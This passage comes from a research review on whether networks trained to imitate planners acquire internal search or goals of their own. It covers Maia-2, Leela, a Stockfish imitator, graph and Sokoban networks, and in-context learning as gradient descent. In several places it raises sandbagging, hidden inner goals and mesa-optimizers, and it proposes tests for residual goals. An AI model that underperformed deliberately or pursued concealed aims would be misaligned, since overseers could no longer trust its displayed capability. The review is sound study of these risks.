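These numbers don't describe Maia-2's chess in general, because Jiao and colleagues selected positions that the network already solves at its highest rating. An output layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so the retraining did not uncover a uniformly strong player behind the weak one. The 172 concepts describe the current position and leave out planning several moves ahead, so they don't address the separate question of whether chess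 networks search. Jiao and colleagues also point out that correcting the moves at the output layer does not show that the rating normally takes effect there.

Maia-2 can represent a threat to its queen and still leave the queen to be captured. A simple explanation is that the prediction loss favors reproducing players' blunders, and the network needs good information about the board to predict which threats weak players overlook. This explanation is simpler than sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, although the behavior looks similar. Researchers worry that AI systems might use sandbagging to hide what they can do. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't establish that language models work the same way or that weak answers reflect deliberate concealment.

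### Estimating the demonstrator

A single account covers the grid-world and chess results. Let z stand for the facts about the demonstrator that the record leaves out, such as the current subgoal or the player's skill. An ideal predictor would calculate

P(next action | record) = Σ P(z | record) × P(next action | z, record),

where the sum runs over all values of z. In words, it works out who is probably acting and averages over what each candidate would do.

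Suppose half the demonstrators in a grid are heading for red and half for blue. At each step, a red-seeker moves left with probability 0.9 and a blue-seeker with probability 0.3. Before the first step, the predictor should give "left" a probability of 0.6. If the demonstrator then moves left three times, the probability that it is a red-seeker rises to 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.96, and the probability of another left step rises to about 0.88. To predict that step well, the predictor has to assign a higher probability to the red goal, even though nobody asks it for that probability.

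The subgoal probe found this pattern as each path unfolded. Karvonen's random openings are also evidence about z, but they are misleading because they suggest weak players who don't exist. Maia-2 receives part of z directly as a rating. In each case, steering replaces the estimate of z. A controller for 2-3 makes the network produce the actions of a demonstrator heading for 2-3, whatever the record suggested, and adding the skill vector makes the chess model predict a stronger player's moves.

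Networks like these have something like a goal slot, a place in the activations that represents an aim and determines which actions follow. A satellite navigation system also has one. It plans a route to whatever address the driver enters, but nobody thinks it still wants to go to the previous address. Kobayashi and colleagues' network went to 2-3 under one controller and to 4-5 under the next, with the same parameters. If the network as a whole had wanted to reach 2-3, it should have kept some tendency to go there after the controller changed.

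The experiments are much better evidence against the learned-patterns hypothesis than against a network-level goal. A network that had only memorized common sequences would be unlikely to follow a new order of subgoals in response to controllers. But an inner agent that predicted demonstrators for its own reasons would have the same slot, and the probes and controllers would work on it too. To detect the agent's own goal, an experimenter would have to look for bias that the slot doesn't explain.

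### The missing test for a residual goal

Researchers disagree about whether to expect such a remainder. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that imitating planners' decisions is especially likely to produce mesa-optimizers, because a competent imitator should recover something close to the planning process. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that imitating humans could lead to extinction, including one by Krueger about the simplicity of optimality, and conclude that all six are flawed. A grid world is far too small to settle the dispute, but it allows a direct test of whether learning from planners leaves a network with an aim that none of them had.

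The demonstrators would be shortest-path programs with many different goals, and the goals would be balanced so that the records as a whole favored no outcome. The experimenter would train a predictor on the records and have it continue the paths of new demonstrators. For each measurable outcome f, such as crossing a green cell that no demonstrator seeks, and each goal g, the experimenter would calculate

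Δ(f, g) = P(f | network continues a demonstrator with goal g) − P(f | actual demonstrator with goal g).

The second probability is usually unknown for human text, which was the main difficulty with Porby's version of this comparison. Here the experimenter wrote the demonstrators and can run them as often as necessary. If the actual demonstrators cross the green cell by chance on 10% of their routes, 10,000 independent runs would measure that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 13% would be easy to detect.

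A rise alone would not establish a residual goal, because the network might favor paths along the walls when the destination is uncertain, and the green cell might be next to a wall. So the experimenter would move the cell, and the excess should follow it. The excess should also appear for every goal g, including the goals of demonstrators that detour to avoid green. It should shrink if crossing the cell means giving up many later chances to cross it, because an agent that wanted to reach green would take those chances into account, while the effect of a mere attraction to green would not depend on them. Finally, the experimenter could use controllers to set the slot to each known goal in turn and check whether the excess persisted.

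Ordinary prediction can also produce behavior that fits no demonstrator. Kobayashi and colleagues' ant network describes each joint's torque by a single-peaked normal distribution. If half the demonstrators would turn left and half would turn right, the best-fitting peak may lie between them, and the ant may walk where no demonstrator would go. Another bias can arise if an experimenter asks a chess predictor to continue a game that White goes on to win. Among players of mixed ability, a risky sacrifice often fails because the follow-up is poor, so it may be rare in games that White wins. The predicted White would then avoid sacrifices that a strong player could win with, and might seem to prefer quiet positions. Neither effect requires a goal, because both come from how the network represents or averages the demonstrators.

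The test also needs a positive control. The experimenter could reward some of the trained predictors slightly for crossing green until the habit persisted, then check whether colleagues who didn't know which networks had the extra training could pick them out. The experimenter could then report a null result with an estimate of the weakest planted goal the test could detect. That result would not rule out a goal about something missing from the list of outcomes, or one that appeared only in larger networks.

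A brief search found no published experiment that used this whole design, though it could easily have missed a small study. Kobayashi and colleagues had most of what it requires, including known goals, several trained networks and controllers for each subgoal, but they were trying to improve reinforcement learning. They observed that the unaided predictor reproduced sequences from its records, which makes an overwhelming residual goal unlikely. They would probably not have noticed a bias of a few percentage points.

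The closest experiment found on leftover goals, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested a language-model agent in a grid where a key normally opens a door on the way to the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of its runs. This resembles a residual goal of collecting keys, but it would also be expected from a model trained on human writing, where characters who find keys usually need them later. Nobody knows the goals of all the people whose writing the model learned from, so the result can't show whether the network has an aim of its own or is reproducing their habits.

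In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) had the control over training that the key experiment lacked. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals learned early sometimes persisted and influenced the ones learned later. The agents learned from rewards, so this result is not direct evidence about predictors, but it suggests a version of the residual-goal test that would be easy to run. An experimenter could train one predictor on the records of red-seekers and then blue-seekers, train another on the same records in random order, and compare how often each predicts a turn toward red when continuing a blue-seeker's path.

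## Internal search in networks trained to imitate planners

A chess engine is harder to imitate than a program that walks to the next colored cell, because the engine chooses a move only after examining thousands of continuations. A network trained to predict the engine's move from the position alone could learn what engine moves usually look like, or it could learn to examine some of the continuations itself. An internal search needs candidates, a way to evaluate them and a way to select one, and evidence of one of these components is easily mistaken for evidence of all three.

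### How Leela learns from search

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source chess engine that pairs a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores one line of play after another and returns most often to the promising ones. The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move and guides the search toward the likelier ones. The value is a forecast of the game's result, and the search uses it to judge the positions it reaches. The engine then plays the move the search visited most.

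Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how training turns these visits into a target for the policy. If a search visits one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times, the targets are 0.75, about 0.19 and about 0.06. The loss is

L = −Σ π(m) ln p(m),

where π(m) is move m's share of the visits and p(m) is the probability the network gives it. This is the usual prediction loss, with a planner as the demonstrator.

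But this planner depends on the network. The network guides the search, the search improves on the network's first guesses, and the network then learns from the improved version, so the next search starts from better guesses. Passive imitation has no such loop. The most-studied version of Leela is a partial exception. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's developers trained this version on searches run with an earlier network, though those searches still came out of the same process of self-improvement. The value output also shares most of its layers with the policy, so those shared layers are trained directly to judge positions. Any planning found inside Leela might therefore come from that training as well as from learning to predict moves.

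### Looking ahead along one line

Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search and studied the policy alone. With one pass through the network per move, the policy plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

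Leela processes the board as 64 squares, each with its own activations, so researchers can test where information about the rook move is stored. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted board by adding, removing or shifting a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's output, so that the difference was more likely to involve calculation than a superficial pattern. They then patched the activations of one square at one layer from the corrupted board into Leela's run on the original puzzle.

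In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, which would matter under any hypothesis. In later layers, the important square was the destination of the first move.

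One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry out part of this transfer. Attention heads copy information between squares, using a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. This head often gives its largest weight to copying from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting that one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

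Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that piece's destination, but left the third move visible. In 60% of the longer puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece could do once it arrived. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

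These results are good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult puzzles that Leela gets right. Learned patterns could still account for some of the results. A network might recognize the knight sacrifice and rook mate as one familiar combination, and represent h4 because that square is part of it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives some evidence against this explanation. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 also copies information from the destination of the fifth move when the squares are related in the same way as in the shorter puzzles. A mechanism that works at different distances ahead looks more like a reusable step of calculation than a store of particular combinations. The effects weakened with distance, and for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random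 network. Cruz says he cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The evidence for search is weaker for the opponent's moves. A search such as minimax has to find the opponent's best reply to each candidate move, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching the square of a reply had much direct effect when that square differed from those of the player's own moves. Cruz's probes could read information about these replies, so the network may use them in a way that patching misses. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious, as when Black's only legal move is to capture the knight.

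### Comparing candidates

Cruz tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Suppose line A begins with a rook move and line B with a queen move. Patching the destination square of line B's third move often raised the probability of the rook move, as expected if the network relied on B's continuation to evaluate the queen move. When both lines had the right pattern of squares, the head in layer 12 copied information within each line separately.

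This shows that the network can represent more than one continuation. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1. Anything that lowers the probability of the queen move will tend to raise the probability of the rook move, even if no part of the network compares the two lines.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations built from sparse features, many of which correspond to recognizable facts such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top-rated moves. Only 7.05% of the features on either list were on both, compared with 0.17% for random lists. The overlap was 1.63%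 when the network rated one move much higher than the other and 8.39% when it rated them about equally.

Leela therefore seems to compute support for different moves in parallel. This is partly due to its design, since the policy calculates each move's score from the activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Candidates and selection are thus present in some form, but nobody has identified a mechanism that evaluates the position at the end of an imagined line and uses the result to score the line's first move.

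### When the look-ahead loses

Leela may calculate correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read a provisional policy after each of the network's layers by passing the activations to the output while removing the contributions of the later layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solved.

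The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination had the same kind of effect as before, and a probe could identify that destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of cases, the solution still ranked first after the last attention layer, and only the final feed-forward layer displaced it.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. Its value output was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play, and tested this by steering. They used ordinary positions rather than puzzles to calculate a direction in the activations that made the policy put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. Adding this direction at layer 13 recovered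 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Making a player more aggressive helps in puzzles, where the answer is often a sacrifice, whether or not the player has already calculated it. The 71.7% figure therefore doesn't show how often caution kept the network from playing a solution it had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The net gain on the whole set was also smaller than the 71.7% figure suggests. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

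Lin and colleagues describe a stranger example in BT4. White can give checkmate immediately with the queen on h7, but the network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defense, though this is a single case study.

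A systematic bias toward safety that overrides a correct plan might sound like the work of an inner agent with its own agenda, but the network could also have learned it from the search used in training. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target would have favored the solution, and the network had departed from the search it was trained to imitate.

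But a habit is enough to explain this departure, as in *ANIMASK*. Unsound sacrifices lose games, and positions where a spectacular sacrifice wins are rare, so caution would usually bring the predictions closer to the target. The final layer also improves play overall. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the policy after the second-to-last layer reached 1670 Elo and the complete network 2268. An agent that wanted safety for its own sake should also give up accuracy for it in ordinary positions, and nobody has reported that.

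### Imitating a fixed engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games between people on Lichess, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The networks learned to predict these estimates. The imitation was passive, since nothing the networks did affected the positions or Stockfish's estimates.

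| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

The imitator also reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, though this rating is not comparable with those in the table. Memorization can't explain its performance, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. A feed-forward network can evidently learn much of a search engine's skill without running that engine's algorithm at test time.

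Whether it does so by searching internally is unknown, because Ruoss and colleagues studied only its play. A network that calculates further ahead one step at a time would need more layers, so the effect of depth offers a small clue. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with 8 solved 79.5%, and those with 16 solved 81.3%. But 4 layers did worse than 2, and 32 did no better than 8. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the large imitator may look ahead as Leela does, since the two are similar in architecture and strength, but this is a guess.

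The way the imitator chooses moves is more informative about goals. Its network receives a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning. Ordinary code outside the network repeats this for every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. The network only evaluates moves, so changing one line of the code to pick the lowest estimate would produce a player that tries to lose, with no change to the network.

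The separation also produces a weakness. Stockfish's estimates in the training data assign every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it takes three moves or five. Many moves therefore look equally good in winning positions, and the imitator sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that uses Stockfish in such positions. A player that wanted to win would presumably notice that it was making no progress, but the imitator has no memory of its last plan and evaluates each position afresh. How fully it appears to want to win therefore depends on the training labels and the code around it.

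Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's chosen move directly. In the small-network comparison, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that predicts the value of every move. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of data, since each position yields one chosen move but about 30 move values. But the values also contain information about the moves Stockfish didn't choose, which a record of its choices leaves out.

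### Finding a path to a named goal

Mazes and graphs are simple enough for researchers to describe most of what a network does. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters that finds paths through trees. Each tree is a branching diagram of 16 numbered nodes, in which every node except the root has one parent. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives a goal node at the tip of a branch, and the root. The network then predicts the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

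To predict the next node at a fork, the network must compute which branch leads to the goal, and it does this by working backward from the goal. Suppose the tree contains the connections 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 5→9, the path starts at 1, and the goal is 9. The first layer attaches each node to its parent and copies the goal to the position where the prediction will appear. The second layer retrieves 5, the parent of 9. The third retrieves 3, and the fourth retrieves 1, the current node. The network has now recovered the whole path and can predict 3 as the next step.

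Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. If the third layer only outputs the node two steps above the goal, its output on any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. With these replacements, the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five steps, the most that five layers can trace up from the goal.

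On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at prompt positions that are no longer used, such as commas, and then joins them where they overlap. When that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favors child nodes with children of their own. This often works because a childless node is a dead end unless it is the goal.

The network clearly has look-ahead, because it calculates future steps and uses them to choose the present one. It is less clear that it searches, because every node has only one parent, so there are no alternative paths to compare when climbing from the goal. The goal comes from the prompt, and if an experimenter names another tip, the same circuit finds the path to it. The network therefore has a goal slot, like the one in the grid-world predictor.

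### Training on answers and training on searches

Some training tasks also let a network imitate a planner without learning to plan. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan used a graph with several long arms leading out from a center. The network receives the graph's connections and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the center to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires finding which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has only one possible successor.

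Ordinary training supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the network can learn to predict almost the whole path by looking up the successor of the last node. This shortcut removes most of the training signal that might have taught it to work backward from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks learned the shortcut and guessed the first step, which on a graph with five arms is right about one time in five. When the researchers hid the earlier nodes and trained networks to predict several steps at once, some networks learned the task because the shortcut no longer worked. Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to work backward despite ordinary next-token training, perhaps because its random trees included many short paths from which it could learn one upward step at a time.

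Another approach is to train the network on the planner's search as well as its answer. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert and colleagues trained networks on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. Some networks were trained only on solutions and wrote the plan immediately. Others learned to write out the search first, including the positions A* considered and their costs, and then the plan. The networks trained on searches did better than solution-only networks that were five to ten times larger and had ten times as much training data.

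Lehnert and colleagues then had the network generate several searches for each puzzle, kept short ones that ended in the best plan, and trained it further on these. The resulting Searchformer solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. All three parts of a search appear in the generated text, and the network itself only has to predict the next entry. The solution-only networks did worse, which suggests that searching without writing out the steps is much harder, though their performance can't show what they did internally.

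In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) show mathematically that a network needs only two layers to carry on such a written search when it is depth-first, meaning that it keeps moving to unvisited neighbors and steps back when it reaches a dead end. In the second layer, one attention head raises the scores of unvisited neighbors and another gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived, so the network steps back only when no unvisited neighbors remain. They also prove that gradient descent can find this solution, assuming that the first layer already works and that the training examples are carefully balanced. Their trained network chose correctly on tens of thousands of steps in random graphs.

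This two-layer network searches without aiming at anything. The target has no effect on which neighbor it chooses and matters only because the search stops there. A deeper network can do better by checking which neighbors lead to the target within a certain distance. Ma and Sojoudi construct a network with k layers that looks ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, for k of at least 3. Three layers give 2 steps, six give 9 and ten give 129. The distance grows so quickly because a node that knows everything within four steps can consult the nodes at the edge of that region, which know everything within four steps of themselves, and so learn about everything within eight.

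By contrast, the main circuit in Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs only one step per layer. The exponential formula describes what transformers can represent, and no one has shown that training produces the deeper versions. Still, the formula undermines one simple argument against internal search, that a network with a few dozen layers is too shallow to look far ahead.

### A planner trained by reward

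If researchers find only parts of a search in networks trained by imitation, they need to know whether their methods could recognize a complete search. A network that learned Sokoban from rewards provides a positive control. It had no demonstrator to imitate, so a plan found inside it can't be a prediction of someone else's plan. The network is recurrent and repeatedly updates an internal state, laid out like the board, before each move.

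In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The experimenter can draw these predictions on the board as a route before the agent moves. Over successive updates, the network extended the route and corrected mistakes in it. When Bush and colleagues wrote a different route into the activations, they could make the agent follow it. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. A search could use that time to look further or revise a bad plan, but a fixed set of reactions would not benefit from it.

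Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the mechanism through the network's weights in *Interpreting Learned Search* (2025). Some parts of the internal state represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The connections between them extend these pushes into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Activation strength acts as an evaluation. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. If two paths compete, the one with stronger activations survives. The algorithm therefore generates, evaluates and selects paths, although unlike a textbook search it handles each box separately and never represents a complete imagined board.

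| Network | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection | Pointed at a new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy | At least two lines represented | Trained, but no mechanism found that scores imagined lines | Fixed formula applied to move scores | Not tested; steering changed its caution |
| Imitator of Stockfish (Ruoss and colleagues) | Supplied by outside code | Estimated chance of winning; mechanism unknown | Made by outside code | Not tested, but the code could pick the worst move |
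| Tree-path network (Brinkmann and colleagues) | One path back from the goal; no rivals | Only a rule of thumb for long paths | The node on the path | Yes, any tip named in the prompt |
| Searchformer | Written in the text | Costs written in the text | Plan written in the text | Yes, new puzzles in the prompt |
| Two-layer graph searcher (Ma and Sojoudi) | Unvisited neighbors | None | Forward first, otherwise back | The target affects only when it stops |
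| Sokoban network | Partial paths in the internal state | Strength of activations | Stronger path survives | New target squares, yes; new kinds of aim, not shown |

The Sokoban network is also a limited control because it keeps its plan in a map of the board, so researchers know where to look and what each location means. The same probes might miss a similar search that a transformer spread across many layers and word positions. Failing to find a complete search in Leela is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be if the two networks had the same design.

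The last column distinguishes a general planner from one tied to a particular aim. Chess problems called selfmates, in which White must force Black to give checkmate, could test this because they reverse the goal but keep the rules. An experimenter could freeze Leela's earlier layers, retrain only its output on selfmates, and repeat Jenner and colleagues' patching on new problems. If the third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and the same heads carried information from it, the look-ahead would work for either goal. If the retrained output could solve only selfmates that resembled ordinary attacks, the look-ahead would depend on the goal it was trained on. The network would then be a less flexible planner, but winning would not thereby be its own goal, because every search it learned to predict was also aimed at winning.

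## In-context learning as an inner optimizer

Leela and the graph networks choose among moves or paths. A language model may run another kind of optimization whenever its prompt contains examples. After "What is the capital of France? Paris" and a few more pairs like it, a model will usually answer the same question about Germany, even though its parameters haven't changed, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn this way by running gradient descent on the examples as they read them. If so, training models to predict has already produced mesa-optimizers.

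The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes two pseudonymous readers who disagree about how to interpret the research. One, davidad, calls the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The other, nostalgebraist, considers it vacuous to call these networks optimizers.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each position it can read, then adds up the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys resemble the query. Standard heads first pass the similarities through softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1. Linear attention omits softmax and uses the raw query-key products as weights.

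Suppose a prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new input x*, and a very small model predicts y = wx. Its summed squared error on the pairs is

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and a gradient step of size η changes the weight to

w − η Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

If w starts at 0, the new weight is η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for x* is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x*).

A linear attention head computes the same sum if its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ, its query is x*, and it multiplies the total by η.

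With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. One step moves the weight to 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. The attention head computes the same prediction directly from the pairs, as 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3, so the weight of 1 never appears anywhere in the network.

The pairs follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6 and one step covers half the distance. Further layers can fit the part of each target that is still unexplained. A weight of 1 accounts for 1 of the first target and 2 of the second, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer applied to these remainders adds 0.1 × [1 × 3 + 2 × 6] = 1.5 to the prediction.

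| Layers | Implied weight | Unexplained targets | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

A step size of 0.2, which is 1/(1² + 2²), would have reached 6 in a single step. Adjusting the step to the spread of the inputs is called preconditioning. When the inputs have many dimensions, preconditioning rescales each direction separately. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* proves that when a single linear attention layer is trained on random regression problems, the weights with the lowest possible loss carry out one preconditioned step.

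### What the trained networks had learned

The algebra shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, researchers in the 2022 experiments trained a one-layer linear network on regression problems with ten examples each. According to the critical essay *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, the trained network made the same predictions as a linear model trained for one gradient step, and its outputs responded the same way to small changes in the input. The two also performed equally well on problems with 5 to 50 examples.

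Deeper networks matched a variant of gradient descent named GD++, not plain gradient descent. GD++ also transforms the inputs between steps and has an extra parameter to tune. According to the essay, the experimenters may have searched for an algorithm that would fit. That suspicion is reasonable, but later theory gives GD++ a rationale, because transforming the inputs preconditions the next step.

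All these networks had been trained to learn from examples, which language models are not explicitly trained to do. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were vectors, and in the simplest task a hidden matrix W turned each vector into the next, with some noise. Each sequence had a new W, so a good predictor had to estimate it from the vectors it had already seen rather than memorize it.

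To do this by regression, the network first has to group consecutive items into pairs, so 1, 2, 4 becomes (1, 2) and (2, 4). In the trained transformers, the first layer attended to the current and previous items regardless of their content, and a probe could recover the previous item from that layer's output almost perfectly.

The clearest results came from linear networks that received each input already paired with its target. The weights of a one-layer network matched the construction almost exactly, with a step size and starting weights learned in training. In a six-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. But they found this smaller version hard to interpret as gradient descent, so for deeper networks they relied on probes and comparisons of performance.

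For standard transformers with softmax, the evidence is less direct. As the context grew, a seven-layer network's error fell almost exactly as the error of seven steps of a preconditioned algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network, but two programs can have the same error and work differently. Probes for the next item also became more accurate from layer to layer, but this would happen in almost any network that builds up its prediction gradually.

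Probes could also read a preconditioned version of the current item, meaning the item rescaled according to the spread of the earlier ones. This is a more specific clue, because a network that fits by least squares needs this quantity and there is little other reason to compute it. The researchers also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. Replacing any layer except the first made little difference when the vectors were long enough. A network that worked by finding the most similar earlier item and copying what followed it would need softmax's sharp selectivity.

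### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained language models with two and four layers on the Pile, a large collection of English text. In some, they replaced ordinary attention layers with "mesa-layers" that solve a least-squares problem outright. These models matched the ordinary ones at two layers and came close at four. The researchers take this as a hint, but not proof, that ordinary transformers do something similar. A layer designed for least squares can be useful in a language model even if no ordinary layer works that way.

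*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that the usual examples of in-context learning differ from regression problems. A large language model has already learned the capital of Germany. The prompt only has to indicate that an answer should come next, since "What is the capital of Germany?" could just as well be followed by a question about Sweden. A regression prompt is unambiguous about the task and contains all the data needed to solve it. A gradient descent explanation of the capitals example would have to specify what small model the network trains and what loss it uses. Task recognition could explain the capitals example, while something like regression could explain number patterns.

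Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for evidence in real models. They point out that the existence of transformer weights that implement gradient descent does not show that pretrained language models implement it. The 2022 construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices are much less sparse. This mismatch is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it looks, because the same computation can be written in different coordinates without any zeros.

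Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news-classification task changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged the eight examples in the prompt. This rules out an exact match with ordinary batch gradient descent, but not every version of the inner-optimizer hypothesis. In a language model, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. With this restriction, two layers like those in the worked example would turn the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5) into a weight of 1.90, and the reversed pairs, (2, 5) and then (1, 2), into 1.88.

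Researchers also dispute whether learning from a prompt resembles fine-tuning, which is further training of the language model's parameters. A 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt changed the internal states of GPT models in ways that resembled the effects of fine-tuning on those examples. As a control, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, measured untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt, and found comparable similarity scores. The scores rose significantly when they used a form of gradient descent consistent with the order in which information passes through the layers, so there may still be some relation. Shen and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently, and they regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis. But these comparisons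 mainly test whether the prompt in effect retrains the language model, and the network could run a small regression internally without resembling a retrained model.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites the regression experiments for the gradient-descent view and lists Bayesian inference as the other main explanation of in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the regression setting "deliberately removes language semantics". This makes the mathematics manageable, but it also excludes whatever a language model does to infer the task from ordinary text.

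### Can the optimizer take another objective?

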